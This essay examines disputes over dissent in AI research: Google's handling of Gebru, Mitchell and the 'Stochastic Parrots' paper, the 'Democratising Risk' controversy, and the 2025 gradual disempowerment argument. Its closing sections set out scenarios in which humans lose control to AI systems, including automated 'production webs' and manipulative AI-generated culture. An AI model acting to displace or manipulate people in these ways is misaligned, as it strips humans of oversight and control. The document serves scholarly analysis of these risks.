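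In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google research executive, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Simonite reports that Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her own and her team members' names. The deadline was 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections to read to her but not hand over. Gebru's notes record complaints that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, but no specific edits. She wrote a six-page response asking how she could revise the paper.

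On 30 November Kacholia asked for confirmation that Gebru would comply. The next day Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave Google once she had had time to prepare her team.

The other email went to an internal list for women and their allies at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories. Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the company had "zero accountability" for it. She also described her treatment over the paper and accused Google of silencing marginalised people.

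Kacholia replied on 2 December, rejecting the conditions and writing that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed. She added that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Dean told staff the next day that Google accepted Gebru's decision to resign. Gebru responded that she had not offered her resignation, VentureBeat reported.

Google and Gebru agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether she resigned or was dismissed. Google's claim that she resigned has some basis, because she had said she would leave if Google refused her terms. But she wanted to negotiate a later departure date, and Google instead ended her employment at once and cited her conduct. An employer does not need to do that if it is merely accepting a resignation, so "dismissal" is the better word.

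Google's order to withdraw the paper or remove the names was plainly an attempt to block it. It is harder to show that Google dismissed Gebru because of the paper's warnings, since she issued an ultimatum and emailed colleagues between the order and her dismissal. Simonite could not establish who had wanted to stop the paper, or why. Some employees suspected that it threatened commercial interests, while others thought that rival teams with closer ties to Google's products resented the intrusion. One researcher called Gebru's behaviour towards colleagues "very far outside the norm". Google said that managers had been guarded with their feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company. Gebru also made a separate claim of discrimination, accusing Google of reviewing her work differently because of who she was.

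### Dean's objections

In his email to staff, which Platformer also published, Dean complained about both procedure and the paper's quality. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had alerted the public relations and policy staff two months earlier. Both accounts can be true, since informal comments differ from a formal review. The group behind the 2018 employee walkouts at Google disputed the two-week rule using data from internal reviews. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. This is only one researcher's experience, but it suggests that Google held this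 paper to an unusual standard.

Dean criticized the paper's quality, saying that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) was based on a draft supplied by Bender, which had 128 references. The draft mentioned several efforts to improve efficiency and reduce bias but argued that they were not enough. Bender said she was open to adding others.

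Dean made a stronger point at a staff meeting in February 2021, a recording of which Reuters heard. He said it was problematic to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when better figures existed (BusinessLIVE, *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, 2021). Gebru answered that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same study.

Dean was right about the 284-tonne estimate. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, published a recalculation. Google had an interest in the result, but it also had the records needed to calculate it. Strubell's team had assumed that the search trained full-sized models in a typical data centre, but Google had used small stand-ins and more efficient equipment. The true figure was roughly 3 tonnes, about 88 times lower than the estimate.

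This correction came out a month after the paper, so Gebru and her colleagues could not have cited it in October 2020. If Google's reviewers already knew the true figure, they could have given it to her. Correcting the estimate would have weakened one example without affecting the warnings about data, research effort and fluent text. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Dean's objection therefore partly answered the paper's argument and was a good reason to ask for a revision, but a poor one for withdrawing the whole paper.

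### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had added a layer of review for some research. According to the story, carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services, facial analysis, the oil industry, China and content recommendation systems. Three employees dated the policy to June 2020.

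Reuters found at least three papers in which Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. For one paper, on recommendation systems, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version said instead that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The researchers also removed references to Google products, including YouTube.

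In February 2021, Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, emailed hundreds of colleagues about the company's edits to another paper. He and his co-authors had shown that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. According to BusinessLIVE, Carlini said company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had made the authors delete their finding about copyrighted content. Google replied that it had no problem with the subject and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms the authors had used inaccurately. That could explain the removal of a word like "breach", which has a legal meaning, but not the change from "concerns" to "considerations".

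These cases are better evidence of a general practice than Gebru's because they involve several authors and no ultimatum. The practice had limits, since Google let all three papers be published. Dean said the company had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" process, so the policy alone does not explain what happened to her.

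### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell had helped write the paper and defended it to executives, arguing that publishing it would show that Google could police itself. After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes from her own work email about incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources. Google had locked her out of its network by 20 January 2021 (Kahn, 2021, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*) and dismissed her a month later (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*).

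Google said Mitchell had repeatedly violated its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential business documents out of the company. Mitchell said on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised such concerns. She also said through a lawyer that the company had ordered her real name removed from the paper.

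Both explanations may be correct. Companies dismiss people for taking confidential files, and Mitchell did not deny moving them, but employees who suspect discrimination also have reason to preserve evidence of it. Simonite's account does not cover how Google treated other employees who had moved similar files. The concerns Mitchell and her lawyers named were about discrimination and Gebru's firing, so her dismissal is weak evidence that Google punished anyone for warning about language models.

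### Protests, the inquiry and a new institute

Signatories of the protest petition called Google's handling of the paper "unprecedented research censorship", Gizmodo Australia reported. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outside supporters had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Bengio left for Apple, and David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment.

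Some researchers also refused Google's money. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 grant, and the conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Queer in AI, Black in AI and a group for under-represented researchers in language technology also ended Google's sponsorship, according to a petition by the AnitaB and GHC community. The petition, which had 469 supporters, urged a large women-in-computing organisation to do the same. A pledge campaign started by No Tech For Tyrants urged people to refuse recruitment by Google.

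When Google's internal inquiry ended in February 2021, Dean apologised for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity" but did not reinstate Gebru. He announced that progress on diversity would count in senior executives' performance reviews, which was close to what Gebru had asked for in the email that Google held against her. Google put Croak in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI and hired consultants to assess racial equity in its AI organisation.

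Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and asked another research director to clarify it. Google began testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and its managers said that most papers would need no extra vetting. But a Google source told Simonite that sensitive or commercial topics would require more input from lawyers and product teams, the groups that critics accused of softening research.

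On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Google ended her employment, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to study AI independently of technology companies. It started with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. Gebru could no longer raise the paper's warning from inside Google, the company that could most directly act on it, but she now had an independent base and a much larger audience. Many AI researchers who read the paper during the controversy found it unremarkable, so Google's attempt to stop it probably contributed to its fame.

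### Hinton's remark in 2023

By May 2023 existential risk had become prominent, and the paper's warnings now competed with it for attention. That month a CNN interviewer asked Hinton about earlier critics, and he replied that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. His concern was that machines would become more intelligent than people and take over.

Meredith Whittaker, who had clashed with Google over AI ethics before leaving in 2019, answered Hinton in an interview with *Fast Company*. She said that people already harmed by AI, including black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs, experienced those harms as existential. She also criticised him for not supporting Gebru and Mitchell when they were taking risks. Two months earlier, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and McMillan-Major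 had written that talk of hypothetical future dangers drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power.

Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity's survival or control over its future, while Whittaker meant a threat to a particular person's life or livelihood. His ranking follows almost automatically from his definition. Hinton compared only the severity of the two dangers, which left the paper's warnings unanswered, though he did not claim they were wrong.

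Carlini, whose paper Google's lawyers had edited, later argued that fears of AI doom mostly took the critics' existing worries one step further, and that the two camps should cooperate instead of fighting. Hinton's remark was not the only cause of their division, which also shows in who publishes with whom.

### The warnings against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The 284-tonne figure was wrong, but the broader warning about energy has held up. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. It expected the total to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI. Dean's confidence in efficiency was also justified. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini system used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. Total use can still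 rise when each request uses less energy, because people make many more requests. Bender and colleagues had anticipated that running models might use more energy than training them. Only a few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, though free downloadable models have made the technology much cheaper to use than the paper implied.

The warning in "Stochastic Parrots" about undocumented and biased data has held up best. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic assessment of AI developers, gave them an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The index had changed its questions and added companies, so the size of the drop means little, but 40 is still a low score. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish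 a summary of their training content, which is much less than the full documentation Bender and colleagues wanted.

Bias in language models has become less obvious but has not disappeared. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported in 2025 that eight models which avoided openly prejudiced answers still made stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health. This partly supports Dean, since developers did find ways to reduce overt abuse. The danger of memorised data was also real. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that one of Meta's models had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, and a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics its models had memorised. Google's reviewers had removed references to this kind of legal risk from Carlini's paper.

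Bender and colleagues wrongly predicted that even large companies could probably not retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing social language. Developers now release new models several times a year and connect them to web search.

"Stochastic Parrots" suggested that work on ever larger models might lead nowhere, which now looks mostly wrong. In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were new and required written proofs, so accidental cues in a test can't explain the scores. But developers had also improved their data and trained models to reason through problems, so size was not the only cause. Bender and colleagues had themselves recommended more careful data curation. Nobody can observe what researchers would have achieved had they spent the same years on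 smaller models, so the paper's warning about misdirected research effort can't be settled.

Bender and colleagues' most disputed claim is that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning, which depends on speakers who share a world and intend to communicate. Many current systems also learn from images and from human feedback on their answers, so the premise no longer fully describes them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the internal workings of one of the company's models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When it wrote rhyming verse, it selected possible rhymes before composing the line. The researchers had a commercial interest in the subject, and their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, these examples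 are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a system "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words.

These findings do not refute every version of the claim that language models don't understand. If understanding means building and using internal representations of facts, there is now direct evidence that models do this to some extent. If it requires an intention to communicate, neither this evidence nor test scores can settle the question. In *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender still rejected the idea that language models understand.

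The "Stochastic Parrots" paper's warning that people would trust fluent text does not depend on whether language models understand language, because a system that understands a good deal can still produce convincing falsehoods. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court cases in which someone had relied on AI-invented material, often citations of non-existent judgments. Many of these people were lawyers, whose training should have made them check. Bender and colleagues attributed the danger to text for which no one is accountable, and judges have begun to hold lawyers accountable by fining those who sign the filings.

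## "Democratising Risk" and dissent within existential-risk research, 2021

Google could dismiss Gebru and Mitchell because it employed them, but researchers who study human extinction depend more on donors. A dispute in December 2021 was partly about whether these researchers would lose funding for criticising ideas their donors held. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) agreed that existential risk deserved study, but argued that their field's methods were unsuited to studying it and might increase the danger. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, Nick Bostrom, was one of their main targets. Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

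Much of the field's money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become exhausting. She and Kemp hoped criticism would make room for other approaches.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that there is value in people becoming more than human, with much longer lives, greater intelligence or digital minds. Total utilitarianism is the belief that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so creating an extra happy person is good in the same way as helping an existing one. Strong longtermism is the belief that people should, at least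 in some situations, choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

Together, these beliefs imply that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate by Jason Matheny that 10¹⁶ people could still live if humanity never leaves Earth. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶), more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, a project that achieved this reduction would be better than one certain to save a billion people now. Bostrom's estimates, which include simulated minds spread across space, are as high as 10⁵⁸.

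When the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability can dominate a decision. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but paying him still has the higher expected value. Defenders of work on AI risk usually reply that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. That is a good reply if their estimates are sound, because a 5 per cent chance of losing everyone alive today is reason enough to act, even without counting future people. Cremer and Kemp doubt the estimates, which rest partly on surveys of machine-learning researchers.

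Cremer and Kemp also object to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp say the definition makes the two morally equivalent. This goes too far, since two outcomes in the same category can differ in how bad they are. But most people would probably not call the first a catastrophe, and a researcher who uses the definition has taken a side on what the future should look like. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having.

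### Vulnerability, exposure and politics

According to Cremer and Kemp, the field's best-known texts mostly list hazards, such as engineered pandemics or advanced AI, and ask whether each could destroy humanity. Climate scientists and disaster planners also look at exposure (who and what is in the hazard's way), vulnerability (how easily the hazard harms them) and response (the harm that countermeasures can do).

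These additions can change which risks look serious. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, focuses on supervolcanoes when it discusses volcanic risk, but a much smaller eruption could be catastrophic if it damaged infrastructure that the rest of the world relied on. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could also threaten civilisation if a war stopped the spraying for a long time, because the warming it had masked would then arrive very quickly.

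Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of treating dangerous technology as if it developed on its own, when armed forces, technology companies and powerful states choose to build it. Research that ignores these choices overlooks ways to change them.

The response to an extinction threat could also be dangerous. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they then kept, and fear of nuclear war helped give American presidents sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp worry that Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" could help an aspiring autocrat. Bostrom discusses a world in which a future invention would let small groups destroy civilisation, and argues that only constant surveillance, preventive policing and effective global governance could then protect it.

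### What each approach would do about AI

Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, though he calls the case for it the most speculative in his book. A government that followed his approach would start with the hazard, an advanced AI with the wrong goals. It would assume that competition makes such a system very hard to prevent, so it would pay for alignment research to help a safe version come first. This is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

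A government that followed Cremer and Kemp would first ask who was building AI and whether the public accepted the risk. It would check which power grids, banks and weapons were coming to depend on AI, and whether they could run without it. It would also consider whether alignment research might speed up AI development by making systems more useful. It might then require developers to disclose more, pay for manual backups, and ask a citizens' assembly whether to impose a moratorium.

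A government could do some of both, but the two approaches rest on different assumptions about whether stopping is possible. Cremer and Kemp point to the 1976 convention against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. They also note that existential-risk researchers are often willing to restrict dangerous biological research. The weather example is fairly weak evidence about AI, which has far greater commercial and military value. A commenter in the later forum discussion doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up such advantages without some form of global governance, which Cremer and Kemp distrust.

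Slowing AI down has since become a much more respectable idea, as the pause letter of March 2023 and Amodei's appeal of September 2026 show. Neither is evidence that a moratorium would hold or that "Democratising Risk" changed anyone's mind.

### The case for democracy

Cremer and Kemp want the field to recruit people with a wider range of values and academic backgrounds, and to submit its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. Their reasons are that everyone has a stake in humanity's future, that diverse groups make better decisions, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill a large share of them.

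Their second reason relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a theorem and computer simulations to argue that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson disputed the theorem's significance in 2014. Even if the theorem is right, it applies only under particular conditions, and voters who share a bias won't correct it by deliberating together. Some commenters on the forum asked how an assembly would represent future generations. Another commenter pointed out that independent central banks seem to produce better results than elected politicians would, and expected a global assembly to cut spending on the risks from AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war.

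Cremer replied that assemblies would not replace experts, just as national climate assemblies have not replaced climate scientists. That answers the worry about expertise but doesn't settle who should decide when an assembly and the experts disagree. A trial with a small part of a foundation's budget would provide better evidence than either side had.

### Twenty-eight versions

Cremer described the paper's reception in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The published paper was version 28. She and Kemp had consulted 20 or more reviewers, choosing about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. Many judged the arguments on their merits, disagreed respectfully and improved the paper.

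Others accused the pair of lacking rigour or having bad intentions. Some said the community was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or was not dominant. According to Cremer, these same people, many of them senior scholars, then tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She did not name them or say what they had done, and she wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were warranted.

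Cremer also reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some readers thanked the authors privately and said they would not have dared to write it, while others agreed with the arguments but asked to remain anonymous.

If her account is accurate, senior colleagues discouraged the paper and tried to block it, but failed. The evidence is one side's recollection, without messages or named witnesses. A commenter who defended the paper partly supported her description of the atmosphere, writing that open disagreement would probably ruin their chances of a job or grant from EA organisations. This commenter was also anonymous, and described a fear rather than something a funder had done.

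A later commenter wrote that Émile Torres, a harsh public critic of longtermism, had originally been a co-author, and that reviewers who knew this could have seen the draft as an attack. That might also explain some reviewers' hostility, but it would not justify trying to stop publication because of what funders might think.

### Replies from funders and critics

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, was among the first to reply. He said he was sorry that the authors had faced discouragement and had to worry about funding. He offered to fund or find other help for anyone who wanted to write a detailed critique of effective altruism or longtermism, and promised to try to consider suggestions by the end of January.

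Other grantmakers responded similarly. One wrote that he would not hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another said that whoever had predicted anger from funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said the organisation was interested in funding critiques.

These assurances are evidence against the idea that funders were threatening critics, and Cremer's post doesn't mention a lost grant. But a funder can easily welcome criticism in public, and a grantmaker can mark down a critic's work without realising that disagreement has affected their judgement. Researchers may also censor themselves to avoid a penalty that no funder intends to impose, a harm MacAskill recognised in his apology.

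Much of the discussion was about the paper's argument. The commenter Rubi wrote that "Democratising Risk" covered too much and skipped obvious replies. For instance, Cremer and Kemp call it "unclear" why differential technological development should work better than bans, but don't give its supporters' reasons. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had reviewed a draft, had made a similar complaint about its breadth. Cremer and Kemp replied that the paper was more like a research agenda, and that it raised unanswered questions about the techno-utopian approach rather than arguing against it.

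That reply is hard to accept because the introduction calls the approach too flawed and risky to rely on, and readers could reasonably expect such a verdict to address the best opposing arguments. The authors' complaint about double standards may still be fair. They said the field had adopted differential technological development with almost no peer-reviewed support, while their own case for democracy had faced far more scrutiny.

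Another commenter objected that "Democratising Risk" misrepresented Bostrom, who had described the dangers of surveillance at length and had discussed it only on the assumption that his hypothesis was true. Cremer answered that Bostrom's intentions mattered less than how readers would use his work, which he had published in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. She was right that policymakers might overlook the assumption, but "Democratising Risk" should have stated it more clearly when it said that Bostrom argued for the need for mass surveillance.

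Cremer and Kemp say that the dominant approach they describe is a simplified type, and that few authors accept every part of it. They found that Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, compared with 24 for one of the few alternative frameworks. The comparison is uneven because the alternative dated only from 2018 and some citations of Bostrom are critical, but his definitions clearly shaped the field. It is less clear that transhumanism or total utilitarianism guided most researchers' daily work, because someone can study pandemics or AI just to prevent the deaths of people alive today.

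### Criticism prizes and the collapse of FTX

In June 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, announced a contest with $100,000 in prizes for critiques. The top awards went to technical reviews, including one of a charity evaluator's cost model and one of a method for forecasting AI. These reviews were useful but did little to challenge who controlled the movement's funding.

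For a few months, funding also became more varied. The FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, began making grants in early 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, FTX went bankrupt the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Many grantees lost money they had been promised or worried about having to return money they had received.

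The day after the bankruptcy, a widely supported forum post called for an independent investigation into whether leading figures in effective altruism had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired a law firm to investigate the charity's role. Effective Ventures later reported that the firm had found no evidence that the charity's staff or trustees had known about the fraud.

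Cremer and Kemp had warned about relying on a few rich technology donors, and FTX's collapse showed how much damage losing one could do. They had not predicted this failure, and Bankman-Fried does not appear in their footnote on the field's billionaire backers. His fraud is also not evidence about whether the field ranks extinction risks correctly. In her 2023 essay, Cremer argued that effective altruism's habit of getting around institutional barriers meant to restrain favouritism and bias eventually damages rigour and fairness.

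In January 2023, a group of anonymous authors posted a long critique that repeated many of the arguments in "Democratising Risk". They said the field was slowly relearning the lessons of disciplines such as disaster risk reduction. When someone asked for examples of suppressed criticism, they answered that there would be few because fear had kept people from publishing. This could be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because there would also be few examples if little suppression had occurred.

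"Democratising Risk" remained available, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) published its argument again as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by researchers at Kemp's own centre.

### The reforms by 2026

Cremer's forum post proposed more drastic changes than the paper did, including breaking up large funding bodies. One commenter asked who could break them up, since most were private foundations, and what many of the other proposals would mean in practice. By 2026, organisations had mainly adopted the proposals that left large donors in control.

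| Proposal | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fund critical work | The 2022 contest, and a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest for essays that might change its views on AI |
| Protect whistleblowers | A small group within effective altruism studied possible organisational reforms in 2023 but could only recommend them |
| Make funding decisions and leaders' meetings transparent | Open Philanthropy already listed its grants publicly in 2021; the organisers of the February 2026 summit on existential risk published attendees' survey answers, but attendance was still by invitation |
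| Give the community control over funding | Forum users have voted since 2023 on how to divide small donation funds |
| Break up large funders and vary the sources of money | Open Philanthropy remained one organisation, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and sought more outside donors |

Few of these changes can be traced to the paper, and the FTX collapse probably did more to put governance on the agenda. Whistleblower protection advanced further outside the movement, through a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law covers certain employees of AI developers, so it does not help a researcher who fears losing a foundation's grant.

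New funding has not necessarily broadened the field's ideas either. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute and several partners launched a £15 million fund, giving researchers an alternative to the usual foundations. But the fund pays for work on AI alignment, the remedy Ord had recommended.

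## Gradual disempowerment and the alignment researchers who set it aside

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. In January 2025 six researchers argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if this work largely succeeded. The six included Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, David Krueger, a co-author of the 2020 research agenda ARCHES, and David Duvenaud, a Toronto computer scientist who had led a team at Anthropic. In the scenario they called gradual disempowerment, people would hand over work and decisions to AI one step at a time, because each step was beneficial, until they could no longer steer the economy, culture or the state.

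Kulveit and his five co-authors shared the AI safety community's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but they described a different route to it. Within days of publication, Kulveit complained that colleagues kept avoiding the argument. Some readers replied that they had considered it and found the scenario unlikely.

### The argument

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with why large institutions serve people at all. This is partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas have so far spread only through human minds. A government that treats its people badly enough loses revenue or faces strikes, so it has a reason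 to keep them healthy and educated whatever its leaders think of them.

AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes institutions' need for people. Competition then makes it hard to hold back, since a firm that keeps human managers may lose its customers to one that doesn't. People's deliberate control over institutions also weakens, because a boycott or protest matters less to an institution that doesn't need the people taking part.

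The last step concerns how the economy, culture and the state affect each other. At present, people can often use one to correct another, as when voters make the state restrain a company. If all three come to depend less on people at the same time, none is well placed to correct the others, and a change in one can make the others worse. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that increase those profits further. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could eventually be unable to secure their own survival, even if no AI seeks power.

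*Gradual Disempowerment* draws some of its evidence from states that live off oil or other natural resources. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less accountable to them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. The protections that exist before people stop being needed therefore matter. The forum essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's starting assumption that institutions are aligned with human interests today.

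### A country without accountants

A hypothetical country shows how the three parts fit together. Its firms start replacing accountants with AI. Those that keep their accountants have to charge more, so they lose clients and eventually switch as well. The same then happens to lawyers, programmers and managers. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and a growing share of business is between automated companies, which buy electricity, computing power and services from one another.

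The government used to raise half its revenue from taxes on wages, and now gets most of it from a few data-centre operators. The former accountants can't strike because nobody employs them. They can still vote, and ministers promise to tax the operators and share out the money. But the operators threaten to move abroad, and the ministry relies on AI to draft the tax law, estimate its effects and run the offices that would collect the tax.

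A mass movement might still force the government to act. But by then AI produces most of the news, entertainment and conversation people consume, and its developers have tuned it to hold people's attention. Some of this material presents human decision-making as slow and dangerous. People who talk to AI companions for hours a day find that plausible, and the movement splits. The tax stays low, and the operators spend the savings on further automation.

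In this story, each remedy depends on a system that has also changed. Redistribution requires a state that answers to voters, and voters need a culture in which they can organise. The story's weak point is that somebody owns the data centres. The accountants have lost their influence to the owners, so thus far power has only passed from some humans to others. Humanity as a whole is disempowered only if the owners lose control too.

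### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described something similar in his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like". He feared that AI would pursue whatever people could measure, such as reported crimes or company profits, instead of the safety or value they wanted. As such systems took over more of society, people would lose the ability to correct them, which Christiano described as humanity going out "with a whimper".

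ARCHES, which Krueger wrote with Andrew Critch, separated the problem of one person directing one AI from the problem of many people living with many AIs. Critch and Krueger argued that solving the first would not solve the second. In 2021 Critch illustrated this with a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other. The companies become so fast and complex that no human can follow what they do, and they gradually use up resources people need to live, such as drinking water and breathable air. Critch thought replacing any one company would change little, because another would take over its role.

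Christiano disagreed, as did Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher. They argued that if everyone had an AI that truly worked for them, it would warn them about the production web and help them stop it. People could end up dead only if their AI systems had failed them, which is misalignment. Critch's scenario, unlike Christiano's own, was supposed to work without AI pursuing the wrong goals. The main objection to gradual disempowerment was therefore about four years old when the paper appeared.

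Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had co-written the review of 383 AI safety papers, developed a similar scenario in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations accumulate and weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. The scenario Kulveit and his co-authors describe does not require such a shock.

### Kulveit's account of the reactions

In February 2025 Kulveit published a post on the forum LessWrong about conversations he had been having for about a year and a half. He described four ways thoughtful people who took other existential risks seriously avoided the topic of gradual disempowerment. He called the account subjective and did not claim his co-authors agreed with it, though some had noticed similar patterns.

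He called one of them a shell game, after the trick in which the pea is never under the cup you are looking at. When he explained how people could lose economic power, listeners said the state would redistribute wealth. When he explained why the state might stop doing so, they said democratic culture would protect people, and when he turned to culture, they looked for an economic or political solution. Each answer was reasonable by itself, but it became an evasion when the listener did not explain why the system they had named would still work. A reader compared this to a bystander effect, in which each specialist expects people in a field they know less about to solve the problem.

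Kulveit also noticed people's attention sliding away from the argument, often towards a more familiar risk. He called this a flinch. One example he gave was an essay by Dario Amodei that predicts cures for specific diseases in some detail, but says little about an economy without human labour except that society will need to have a conversation about it. The difference is real, but Amodei trained in biophysics and may simply have had more to say about medicine.

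Other listeners left the problem for future aligned AI to solve. Kulveit objected that this assumes somebody will ask those systems for an answer and act on it. Finally, he thought that local incentives discouraged attention to the problem. People at AI companies had reasons not to dwell on the harm that successful products could do, and safety researchers outside the companies had built their careers and networks around other threat models. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took the subject seriously.

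The post includes neither a count of the conversations nor replies from the people he describes, who might remember those conversations differently. It is better evidence of how it feels to give a warning than of why others failed to respond.

### What readers replied

One reader told Kulveit that he was wrong to psychoanalyse people. The reader wrote that most of them heard a short summary, thought it mistaken and didn't trust the authors enough to spend time on the details. This reader had stopped after the executive summary because the scenario seemed to need too many uncertain steps. The reader expected AI to advance faster, power to be more concentrated and alignment to be harder than the argument assumed, but admitted that these reasons were shallow and might be wrong.

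Other readers stressed the effort that reading took. Many people had grand theories about what AI would do to civilisation, and most were bad, so readers dismissed new ones quickly. A defender replied that the paper's introduction took ten minutes to read and little effort. One critic, who knew the authors and related work, had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still hadn't found it easy. This critic also predicted that making the arguments 50 per cent better would win few new readers, but a recommendation from someone prestigious would convince many. If so, neither attention nor neglect from the community was a reliable sign of the argument's quality.

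Lack of time can also keep people who agree with a warning from acting on it. One commenter admitted supporting many ideas online and never mentioning them again, and suggested that authors explain why readers should drop their current work for a new problem.

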